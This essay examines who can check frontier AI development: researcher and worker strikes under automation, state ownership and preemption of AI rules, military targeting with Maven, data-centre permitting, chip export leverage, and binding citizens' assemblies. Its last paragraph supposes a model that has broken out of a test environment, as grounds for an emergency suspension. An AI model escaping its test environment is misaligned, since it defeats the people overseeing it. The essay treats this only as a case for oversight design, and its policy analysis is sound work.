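Writers, artists and publishers supply the work that models learn from but have trouble withholding it. A developer that already has a copy of a book no longer needs the author's cooperation. Studios also own most film scripts, so screenwriters depend on them to refuse a licence or sue. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the guild's attempts to change this, including a December 2024 letter urging studios to stop the unauthorised use of writers' work and two court briefs in October 2026 supporting The New York Times against Microsoft and OpenAI.

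Lawsuits have produced more money than bargaining has. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about eight days of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, to settle a case over pirated books. American competition law exempts employees' unions, but independent authors who tried to set a common price for future licences could break it. People who produce new data, such as experts paid to grade a model's answers, can withhold something a developer still needs, but they are often scattered contractors who have never met.

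### How long the leverage lasts

Researchers can stop development only while companies need them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

The 46% figure covers only tasks that staff chose to hand over, which may be easier to automate than the rest. Researchers also decide what to study, work on problems that take weeks and check the agents' results, so the figure does not mean that agents could replace 46% of researchers. The agents' success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

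Even partial automation can weaken a strike. Suppose, for illustration, that agents could do 46% of the work at a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, that people had to do the other 54%, and that checking the agents took no time. One unit of output is the amount of work one researcher could do without AI.

| Situation | Everyone at work | 500 on strike | All 1,000 on strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |
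| Automation, with the same amount of work | 1,000 | 926 | 0 |
| Automation, with as much work as staff can handle | 1,852 | 926 | 0 |

If the company had used automation only to lighten its staff's workload, the 500 who stayed could do almost everything, and the strike would reduce output by 7%. If it had used automation to do more research, the same strike would halve output. The second case is more realistic because frontier developers are racing one another, and losing half its output would hurt the company. As long as people have to do any essential part of the work, a strike by all of them would stop everything. But the company could keep going with a much smaller group of loyal staff than it needed before automation.

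Automation also reduces the number of people who know about a company's unreleased models. A laboratory with a few dozen researchers would have fewer potential whistleblowers than one with thousands.

DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that researchers are replaceable. Newspaper printers offer two precedents. In 1974 New York's printers let the Times and the Daily News automate typesetting in return for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 people. In 1986 some 5,500 workers at Rupert Murdoch's British newspapers went on strike after the company had secretly equipped a new plant. The company dismissed them and printed without them, and the strike collapsed after a year. The New York printers bargained while the newspapers still needed them, and their guarantee remained in force after the machines arrived. AI researchers could similarly seek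 a lasting right to refuse work or to contact regulators, but someone outside the company would need the power to enforce it.

OpenAI's figure has little bearing on electricians, because agents that write research code cannot wire a building. Demand for data centres has made electricians more valuable. A strike would delay new clusters but barely affect existing ones, which need few people to run. Many American electricians also work under contracts that send disputes to binding arbitration, and federal law generally forbids unions to strike against one company to put pressure on another. Electricians employed by a contractor could not lawfully stop work to make an AI developer change its training plans. Few would want to strike for that purpose anyway, since building data centres provides much of their work.

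Chip workers are at a narrower bottleneck, because a long stoppage at TSMC would hold back every frontier developer that needs new chips. But TSMC's workers in Taiwan have no union of their own, and a modern chip factory can run for some time with few people. When Samsung's largest union struck over pay in July 2024, it said about 6,500 people took part. Samsung reported no disruption to production, and the strikers returned within weeks without a deal. At SK Hynix, which makes memory for AI chips, workers won a tenth of operating profit as bonuses in 2025, which gives them a direct interest in selling more. South Korean law also lets the labour minister suspend a strike for 30 days if it threatens the national economy.

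## When the state controls or shields the compute

South Korea's labour minister can suspend a chip strike to protect the national economy, which puts the government on the side of production. Licences, land-use rules and purchasing conditions have a similar weakness, because they must be enforced by a state that may own the compute, depend on it or want to protect the companies that own it.

| The state's role | Example | What happens to enforcement |
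|---|---|---|
| Owner | China, whose state-owned telecoms companies run AI clusters | The government would have to punish itself |
| Dependent customer | The US Defense Department, which uses Palantir's Maven system to help choose targets | Punishing the supplier disrupts the government's own work |
| Protector | The US government, which is trying to override state AI laws | Other authorities lose the power to punish |

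A fine on a state-owned cluster only moves money between public accounts, so S in the inequality C < pS + R is close to zero. A state that depends on the compute as a customer is reluctant to impose a sanction, which lowers p, the chance of one. A state that protects whoever controls the compute makes sanctions by others less likely, which also lowers p.

### Governments that own compute or rely on it

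State-controlled China Telecom announced in 2024 that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on Chinese-made chips. Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance also have large clusters, but the government has leverage over them too. Stanger writes that the internet regulator privately negotiates the real terms of its model reviews with a few national champions.

Public deliberation does take place in China. In 2005, officials in the town of Zeguo asked a random sample of residents to rank 30 building projects, then funded those at the top of the list. But they did so by choice. If they had ignored the ranking, residents could not have voted for an opposition party or taken their complaint to an independent court.

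The US government owns much less AI hardware than American companies do. El Capitan, a government supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 processors, each roughly comparable to an H100 for AI work. Together they provide about 2.5% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using in December 2025. The government therefore depends on private developers for frontier models and has an interest in staying on good terms with them.

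The US government's voluntary scheme for early access to models gives the public little to discuss. Stanger explains that under a June 2026 order, developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that the National Security Agency (NSA) selects through a classified test. Officials showed the detailed rules to a handful of companies and do not plan to publish them. The NSA was also reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model by April, so the agency that selects the models is probably also a customer for them.

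### Maven and the war on Iran

Maven began as the drone-footage project that Google's staff protested in 2018. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system, now supplied by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but several teams could have worked at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent checking each target. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

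The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If the intelligence was out of date, officers could have made the same error without AI, though a faster system leaves them less time to notice mistakes.

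Anthropic's contract would probably not have prevented the strike. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare, which does not include strikes on targets that a person approves. The Defense Department's own directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can change it.

Courts are unlikely to step in. After American missiles destroyed a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998, its owners sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to judge a military decision of that kind. Foreign regulators have even less power, and the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems.

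Congress was the public body best placed to set limits beforehand. It could have made Maven's funding conditional on checking that the intelligence behind each target was recent, or on independent audits of civilian deaths. It has legislated on military AI before, stating in 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A citizens' assembly could not review individual targets, which are secret and change quickly. But in peacetime it could have debated a general rule for checking targets, which would reveal nothing about any operation. Congress would still have had to adopt the rule, and the military would have had to obey it under pressure to strike quickly.

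### How preemption works

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can expressly override state rules. Courts can also infer preemption when no one could obey both laws, when a state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when federal regulation leaves no room for state rules. In each case the power comes from Congress. A president can order officials to sue a state, but that order does not cancel the state's law.

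Congress has so far refused to use this power against state AI laws as a whole. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The administration then tried other means, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out:

- In December 2025, Executive Order 14365 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
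- In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July, the Federal Trade Commission invited comments on a statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict.

None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has authority to preempt state law. But a government can discourage regulation without winning in court. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based mostly on notices, before any judge had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Legislators had already postponed the original law, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

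A federal statute would be a firmer obstacle. In June the House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their later, narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of what California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require. The bill would preserve state procurement rules and generally applicable law, so California could probably still bring public nuisance cases like its suit against OpenAI.

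On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules stricter than the federal one. If Congress set a ten-day deadline for reporting serious incidents, for example, a state could keep a shorter one.

| Federal approach | California, now 15 days | New York, 72 hours from January |
|---|---|---|
| A floor | 10 days | 72 hours |
| A ceiling | 10 days | 10 days |
| A moratorium with no federal rule | No deadline | No deadline |

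Many laws are harder to rank than deadlines. One state might require more testing and another heavier fines, and somebody would have to decide which law protects people more. If a federal agency decided, an administration hostile to state rules could use that power to strike them down.

### Overriding local refusals of data centres

A state can usually override its towns and counties because they get their powers from the state. West Virginia, for example, forbids local governments to limit the creation of data centres "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. Legislators there cited competition with China and the threat of cyberattacks. A vote like the ones Ohio towns held in November would have no effect in West Virginia.

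Other states may hesitate to copy it. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) says that state preemption worked for housing but is unlikely to rescue something as unpopular as data centres. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports polling in which 71% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, up from 42% a year earlier. Legislators have noticed this opposition. Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) found that about 11% of the data centre bills in the 2026 sessions offered new or larger incentives, compared with 32% in an earlier review.

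No federal statute overrides local bans on data centres. The law firm Bracewell (2026) publicised a suggestion that the federal government could try to override them, with gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as precedents. These two precedents differ a great deal.

A company needs a certificate from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to build an interstate gas pipeline. The certificate lets the company build despite local opposition and take the land it needs, with compensation. In 2021 the Supreme Court held 5–4 that this includes state-owned land. States still have strong power over pipelines because the Clean Water Act requires their approval on water quality. New York refused that approval to the Constitution Pipeline in 2016, and the developers cancelled the project in 2020. A June 2026 summary of the *American Energy and Mineral Infrastructure Act of 2026* from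 Senator Armstrong's office proposed moving the water review into the federal certificate to prevent "political vetoes by one state".

States have kept far more control over power lines. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a line may need approval from every state it crosses, so one state can block a project its neighbours want. Congress gave FERC a limited power to approve lines itself in 2005. Vinson & Elkins' *Feds May Need Power To Take State Lands For New Grid* (2021) recounts that a federal appeals court then held that this power did not apply when a state refused approval. Congress amended the law in 2021 to cover refusals. Even so, Ferrey (2026) finds that federal and state courts have upheld states' power to block federally supported lines.

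In the latest change, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026. St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, calls it the most ambitious attempt in decades to speed up high-voltage transmission projects. The act also cuts the time limit for suing over energy projects from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

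The new law helps data centres get electricity but does not force a town to accept one. Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, report that the law reduces states' powers over water quality and some interstate lines, but most data centres stand on private land and still need state and local permission. The law also requires regulators to charge large data centres for the grid upgrades they need. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, cites an estimate from one sponsor's office that they could pay $55 billion towards transmission over ten years, about $35 billion more than under current policy. These payments could weaken local opposition over electricity bills without overriding local decisions.

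Congress would find a general override of local bans harder to justify than the pipeline law. A pipeline needs a continuous route, so one refusal can make the rest of the route useless, while a company refused one data centre site can usually look for another. The case for an override would be stronger if many states adopted bans. The government could also offer federal land, where local zoning has much less force. In 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centres.

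Some members of Congress want to strengthen local refusals instead. Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan's Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026) describes a Republican bill that would protect municipalities from developers' lawsuits when they reject a data centre. Such a law might have helped Saline Township, which gave in within weeks of being sued.

### Elections, courts and legislatures

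Elections can change which companies a government protects. In November, voters gave Democrats control of Congress and elected new governors in at least nine states who had campaigned on pausing or restricting data centres. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, links the result to a $2.5 trillion sell-off in technology shares, which suggests investors expected the result to matter. But Trump can still veto bills, and voters choose between candidates who differ on many subjects besides AI. Voters also cannot judge a classified test or a secret military use of a model.

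Courts act faster when a government takes action against a company than when it shields one. Anthropic got most of the Defense Department's measures blocked within a month because it could show how the measures were harming it. A resident who thinks the government should have restrained a developer usually can't show a comparable injury. Congress can also make it harder to sue, as it did with the new 150-day limit.

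A legislature can withhold money as well as pass laws. In 1973 Congress cut off funds for American bombing in Cambodia, and the bombing stopped that August, after more than four years. Legislators who want to limit a government's use of AI face the same problem of delay, since they often learn about a use only after it has become routine.

Federalism has protected the public's influence over land and some disclosure rules. It cannot limit military use of compute, because California has no authority over the Pentagon's Project Maven. China's provinces offer no equivalent protection, because the central leadership chooses their leaders.

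### Chips and markets as pressure between states

Another government can pressure a state that owns or protects compute. Taiwan successfully pressured Uber and Meta by threatening their market access, but a state can retaliate in ways a company cannot.

In June 2025 Canada was about to collect a tax on large digital companies, most of them American. President Trump broke off trade talks, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened to impose tariffs on countries that kept digital taxes or regulations and to restrict their access to American chips. The threat protected American companies from foreign governments much as preemption would protect them from California.

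Chip supply could be a more powerful lever because frontier developers continually need new hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there. China responded to American pressure in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which many manufacturers need. It later suspended the broadest restrictions as part of a truce.

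Cutting off chip supplies does not disable the chips a country already has. If a compute holder had planned to double its stock in a year and lost all new supplies, it would end the year with half the chips it had expected. It could still train models in the meantime.

Governments have used their control over chip sales for their own security and income. No citizens' assembly asked for the US export controls on chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Earning money from chip sales gives a government another reason not to restrict them.

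### Taiwan

Taiwan would be the most likely place for citizens to attach conditions to the supply of frontier compute, because it has unusual experience of public deliberation and TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there. But officials in the economics ministry decide which chip exports need a licence.

In June 2025, Taiwan's government used its export-licensing authority to add the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers. In September it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's diplomatic office, and suspended the limits two days later when South Africa agreed to talk. Neither decision went through a public deliberation. The government also profits from the exports it licenses, because its development fund owns about 6% of TSMC.

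Citizens have an indirect say through elections and perhaps a more direct one through referendums. Taiwan's referendum law covers major policies but excludes budgets, taxes, pay and appointments, so a question about export policy might qualify. It would pass only if yes votes outnumbered no votes and came from at least a quarter of eligible voters. In August 2025, about 74% of those voting supported restarting a nuclear plant, but the proposal failed because they made up less than 22% of eligible voters.

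Protest has also worked in Taiwan. The trade deal with China that led protesters to occupy parliament in 2014 never took effect. But those protesters opposed an agreement their own government wanted, while a demand to restrict chips for American developers would put Taiwan at odds with the United States, which supplies most of its weapons. An assembly could ask for something milder, such as requiring large buyers to disclose how they use the chips, but Taiwan would still face any American retaliation alone.

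### Countries with little compute

Most countries have neither frontier clusters nor a company like TSMC. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped how many advanced chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and negotiated with individual governments instead. Citizens of the buying countries had no say in either approach.

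These countries can still regulate how people use AI within their borders, as long as their institutions can manage without a particular supplier. Renting a cluster to a foreign developer gives a government some physical control over the machines, but the developer may be able to move its work elsewhere. Running an open model locally gives the government more independence, but no say in what the frontier companies train next.

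Europe has more leverage than its hardware alone would give it. It has 5% of the world's compute and a single frontier laboratory, according to an essay Landemore cites, but it also has ASML and a market that developers would be reluctant to lose. It would have to use both carefully, because ASML buys essential parts from the United States.

Smaller countries would have to act together to influence a training run. In the earlier invented example, five countries together could make a developer accept a delay that cost it $2 billion. If American tariff threats persuaded three of them to withdraw, the remaining two could threaten a loss of only $2 billion. That would equal the cost of the delay, so the developer would have no financial reason to give in. A coalition would therefore need to agree in advance on how to share the cost of retaliation. Since 2023, a European Union law has allowed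 the bloc to respond collectively when a foreign government uses trade to force a change in policy.

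## Whether citizen bodies should have binding power

A group of countries strong enough to make a developer delay a training run could let a citizens' assembly decide whether to demand the delay. Many supporters of deliberation would welcome that. In Britain, the campaign Pull the Plug wants the government to fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Critics answer that large parts of the public have misjudged vaccines, genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Defenders reply that assembly members soon become informed, because organisers pay them for their time and let them question experts.

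The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a more basic objection, which would apply even if assemblies decided well.

### Blind deference

*Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) calls deference blind when people have no reason to expect a decision-maker to choose as they would themselves with enough information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who follows a group with similar values does not, even if that voter knows little about the subject.

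People outside an assembly have no comparable reason to trust its majority. Suppose a 100-member assembly votes 60 to 40 to allow a risky model. Both sides heard the same evidence, and someone who did not take part cannot tell which side they would have joined.

*Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) sets out a dilemma for anyone who wants to make the decision of an assembly's majority binding. They might argue that assemblies decide well, but then it is unclear why the members should resemble the public. A panel that included foreign experts, or left out people with a stake in the result, might decide better. Or they might argue that the members are like everyone else. But deliberation changes members' minds, as it did over algorithm disclosure at Taiwan's 2024 assembly, so by the end they resemble the public less than they did at the start.

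Lafont also doubts that bypassing the public would work. In the panel discussion *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023), she points out that a law on vaccines or lockdowns achieves little unless people cooperate, so somebody has to persuade them anyway. This argument is weaker for stopping a training run, which a few companies can do without anyone else changing their habits, than for withdrawing a model that millions of people use.

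Her main objection is strongest when an assembly would take a decision away from voters or their representatives. Company executives now decide what to train, and the public defers to them at least as blindly as it would to an assembly. But a legislature that can make an assembly's decision binding on a company could also make the decision itself, so the assembly's supporters have to show that it would decide better than both the company and the legislature.

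The only power Lafont would deny assemblies is the power to make decisions that bypass the wider public. She would let campaigners use assemblies' findings to challenge majority opinion, and she supports a scheme in which an assembly screens citizens' proposals before parliament considers them.

### Selection by lot as representation

Landemore, who proposed the global charter for AI, thinks a lottery can represent people better than an election. Elections favour people who stand out, and elected chambers are far wealthier, more educated and more male than the population. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of serving. Landemore writes in The Preamble's *What if Representative Democracy Isn't the Only Way?* that she resisted this conclusion for a decade or more and first looked for ways to repair the electoral system, such as limiting money in politics.

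Mansbridge, in her *Introduction* to a symposium on Landemore's book *Open Democracy*, notes that the ancient Athenians chose the members of their Council of 500 by lot and thought the council acted for the whole city. On this view, people can represent others who had no part in selecting them.

Modern lotteries are less equal than the theory suggests, because people can decline. Brett Hennig, whose Sortition Foundation recruits members for assemblies, says in *Debating Sortition* that organisers typically send 10,000 invitations and that educated people are much more likely to accept. A second draw among the volunteers corrects for education, age and other known characteristics, but it cannot correct for everything. Sonia Bussu, another panellist, says that invitations may never reach homeless people or recent immigrants, and that people who distrust the government may throw them away.

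Even a perfect lottery would leave a close decision partly to chance. If 55% of the public would approve a model after hearing the evidence, a random panel of 100 people has about a 13% chance of producing a majority against it. With 1,000 members the chance falls below 0.1%, but 1,000 people cannot all talk to one another. This risk matters little when a panel only gives advice, but a binding panel could impose a decision that most informed people would reject.

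Daniela Cammack, a political theorist who also contributed to the symposium, thinks Landemore neglects the strength of numbers. Athens held mass meetings that typically drew about a fifth of its citizens, and Cammack argues that crowds remind leaders that the people can overpower them. A small assembly lacks that strength, even when its decisions are legally binding.

### Confirmation by voters or legislators

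Landemore agrees that lotteries are not enough. In her symposium reply, she writes that the whole system needs referendums to be legitimate, and that citizens should be able to start them by collecting signatures.

British Columbia combined a citizens' assembly with a referendum. In 2004 an assembly of about 160 citizens recommended a new voting system, and the province had promised beforehand to put the recommendation to a referendum. The next year 57.7% of voters supported it, but the government had set a threshold of 60%, so the old system stayed. Nobody outside the assembly had to accept its recommendation, although the threshold let a minority of voters block the change.

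A referendum answers Lafont's objection only if people judge the proposal for themselves. She imagines a proposal that wins 80% of the vote instead of 65% because people without an opinion follow the assembly. The result would look like overwhelming public support, and opponents would find it harder to reopen the question.

Referendums on every new model would be impractical, but legislators could confirm an assembly's decisions more often. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a reply to Lafont, suggests pairing an assembly chosen by lot with an elected chamber, so that the public can scrutinise a proposal before it becomes law. GLOBALCIT's *Representing European citizens* raises the difficulty that, when the two disagree, the assembly is only advisory if the elected chamber prevails, but if the assembly prevails, a few people chosen by lot can overrule representatives whom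 millions elected.

A law could avoid both outcomes by putting an assembly's decision into effect after, say, 60 days unless the legislature voted to reject it. This would be L2 on the Democracy Levels scale. Elected representatives would keep the final say, but they could no longer defeat a recommendation by ignoring it. Lafont might still object to decisions that took effect because legislators had not paid attention, so the rule would work best for a few well-publicised questions.

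### Cost and better administration

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that participation uses a lot of resources in ways that lead to injustice, overlaps with existing oversight and creates its own moral blind spots. He would instead make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

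Maas and Moreno Inglés read Himmelreich as arguing that coercion, pervasive effects or involvement in a shared system of cooperation could justify the burden of participation, but that AI itself adds none of these. He attributes AI's pervasive effects to the society around it. They reply that AI and society are inseparable, because developers build a particular idea of fairness into a system, which then applies it to everyone it assesses. They agree with him that involving everybody would be impractical, and want representative groups to take part instead.

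The cost depends on how many decisions the public would make. France's climate convention cost more than €5 million. Twenty such assemblies a year would cost a little over €100 million, or about 0.2% of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026. That seems affordable for decisions about frontier models. Holding an assembly for every chatbot a city council buys would be far too expensive, and Himmelreich's remedy suits those purchases much better.

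His complaint about overlap is also weaker for training runs, because no American agency yet has the power to refuse one. Congress could create such an agency without creating an assembly, but somebody would still have to set the agency's risk limits, and One Project would give that task to citizens.

### How well assemblies reason

Landemore cites several studies in reply to the political scientist Christopher Achen, who worries about groupthink and who agrees to take part. In a randomised trial on healthcare questions, deliberation increased participants' knowledge of the evidence. Three other studies found that well-run deliberation led people to persuade one another with reasons instead of becoming more polarised. A comparison of Irish debates on abortion found that deliberation was better in the citizens' assembly than in a parliamentary committee.

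These studies are good evidence that ordinary people can learn about a difficult subject and discuss it sensibly. They do not show that an assembly can estimate how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon. A person can learn a great deal in six weekends and still know far less than a specialist. The studies also all date from 2021 or earlier, so none tested judgements about today's frontier models.

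Landemore also relies on the Hong-Page theorem, which describes when a diverse group solves problems better than a group of the most able individuals. The philosopher Joshua Cohen points out in the symposium that the theorem assumes everyone has the same goal. The theorem might therefore help justify including varied people in a search for a model's faults, but it cannot be used to decide how to weigh safety against the benefits of an earlier release.

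Poor understanding may also be the organisers' fault. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* blames them for not ensuring that participants understood enough. It describes the Odyssean Institute's process, which gives participants the results of structured interviews with experts and computer models of possible outcomes. Such help makes participants better informed but also gives more influence to whoever prepares it.

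### Who steers the assembly

The political scientist Samuel Bagg supports lotteries but not legislatures chosen by lot. He argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that writing laws is too open-ended a task for people with little preparation. They would have to compare priorities across many subjects, and would depend on facilitators and experts to frame the choices. Longer training would make them more independent, but it would also give lobbyists more time to win them over. Professional regulators tend to favour an industry when they rely on it for information, and Bagg expects lay members to be at least as vulnerable.

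A company has little reason to manipulate an assembly it can ignore, but if the assembly's decisions are binding, a few votes can be worth a lot of money. Six members changing sides would reverse a 55–45 decision. If a delay would cost the company $2 billion, as in the earlier invented example, it could spend $10 million on each of the six and still save more than $1.9 billion. Bribery would be a crime, but a company could legally build a reputation for offering former members good jobs. A secret ballot would make such rewards harder to target, and the law could bar members from working for AI companies for several years.

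Software gives organisers another way to steer the result. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, warn against giving a language model the transcripts of a discussion and presenting its summary to the group as "what you said". Practitioners told them that this puts a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. They prefer a first draft that a facilitator has checked and the members then revise. It would also be sensible for an assembly judging an AI developer to use another company's model, and to keep the full transcripts so that members could check what the summary left out.

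Bagg proposes giving citizens narrower questions. A "citizen oversight jury" would hear rival claims about a particular case and judge them against a standard fixed in advance, as a trial jury does. For example, it could decide whether a developer had given outside evaluators the access that the law required. Each side would present its own evidence, so no single facilitator would control the briefing. Somebody would still choose the cases and write the standard, but outsiders could more easily notice bias in a short, specific question than in a long programme of lectures.

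### One decision, divided

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, also divides the work, but gives assemblies a broader task than Bagg would. Xiyue argues that they are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and later to judging whether institutions acted legitimately. The essay considers assemblies poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share.

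Suppose a company wants to release a model that could contribute to an accident killing 1,000 people. Independent evaluators put the chance of such an accident within a year at 1 in 10,000, but think it could be anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000. An assembly has already set a limit of 1 in 5,000. These figures are invented, and real estimates for a frontier model would probably be less certain.

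| Question | Kind | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is acceptable in return for the model's benefits? | Value | An assembly, with confirmation by the legislature |
| How likely is the accident, and how far do safeguards reduce the risk? | Fact | Independent evaluators working for a regulator |
| Did the company give the evaluators the access the law requires? | Fact | A citizen oversight jury |
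| What happens if the company releases the model anyway? | Enforcement | The regulator and courts, using penalties the legislature has set |
| Did the regulator apply the limit properly? | Review | A new assembly |

The model passes if the regulator uses the central estimate, which is half the limit, and fails if it uses the highest, which is two and a half times the limit. The choice between the estimates depends on how cautious people want to be when the evidence is poor. If the assembly does not say which to use, the regulator's staff will have to decide, and they could reverse the outcome without changing the limit.

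The assembly would also have to decide whether a small chance of a disaster is worse than occasional single deaths. An annual 1-in-5,000 chance of 1,000 deaths averages out at one death every five years, but people may reasonably think the risk of disaster is worse. The assembly would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each model or to all of them together. If 15 models each carried a separate 1-in-5,000 risk, the chance of at least one accident within a year would be about 1 in 330.

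If the assembly told the regulator to use the highest estimate, the company could add safeguards. Safeguards that cut the risk by two-thirds would lower that estimate to 1 in 6,000, and the model would pass. The evaluators would judge whether the safeguards had reduced the risk that much, and the assembly would not need to meet again.

If the company released the model without permission, the assembly could do nothing by itself. It could recommend a penalty large enough to deter the release, but a legislature would have to authorise that penalty and a court would have to make the company pay.

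The division is imperfect because members cannot choose a limit sensibly without learning about the model's likely benefits, and a company could exaggerate those during the briefing. Bagg's concern about open-ended tasks therefore applies to the first row of the table. It would help to let critics and supporters of the company each propose a limit and defend it before the assembly, though members should be free to choose another.

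### Assemblies and the pace of releases

In 2025 Anthropic released three versions of Opus, then its most capable line of models, in May, August and November. France's climate convention took almost nine months, partly because the pandemic delayed its final session. An assembly of that length that started with the May release would have reported about eleven weeks after the November one. A developer that had to wait for a new assembly before each release would have to give up most of its releases. If it did not have to wait, the assembly would be judging models that the company had already replaced.

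Shorter meetings would narrow the gap but leave less time to learn. Taiwan's 2024 assembly lasted one day, which would hardly be enough to examine a frontier model.

A standing panel would be faster because its members would already know the subject. It might have 100 members serving for two years, with a quarter of them leaving every six months. It could meet over two weekends within Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would leave more time for evidence from both sides. But a standing panel would be easier to capture, since companies would have two years to win its members' trust. Drawing a smaller jury from the panel at short notice for each case would reduce that risk.

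Rules set in advance avoid most of the delay. In the invented example, the assembly set its limit before the company applied, so only the evaluators' work delayed the release. But the assembly could not foresee every kind of model. To allow for this, its rule could expire after a year or two, or apply only to the dangers that members had considered, with any new ones going to the standing panel.

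Emergencies allow even less time, so Xiyue suggests that an assembly decide beforehand what officials may do in them. For instance, it might let a regulator suspend a model for 14 days without a hearing if the model had broken out of a test environment, but require the standing panel's approval for anything longer. Officials could then act within hours. The suspension would end automatically unless the panel extended it, so officials could not make a temporary power permanent by delaying the review.
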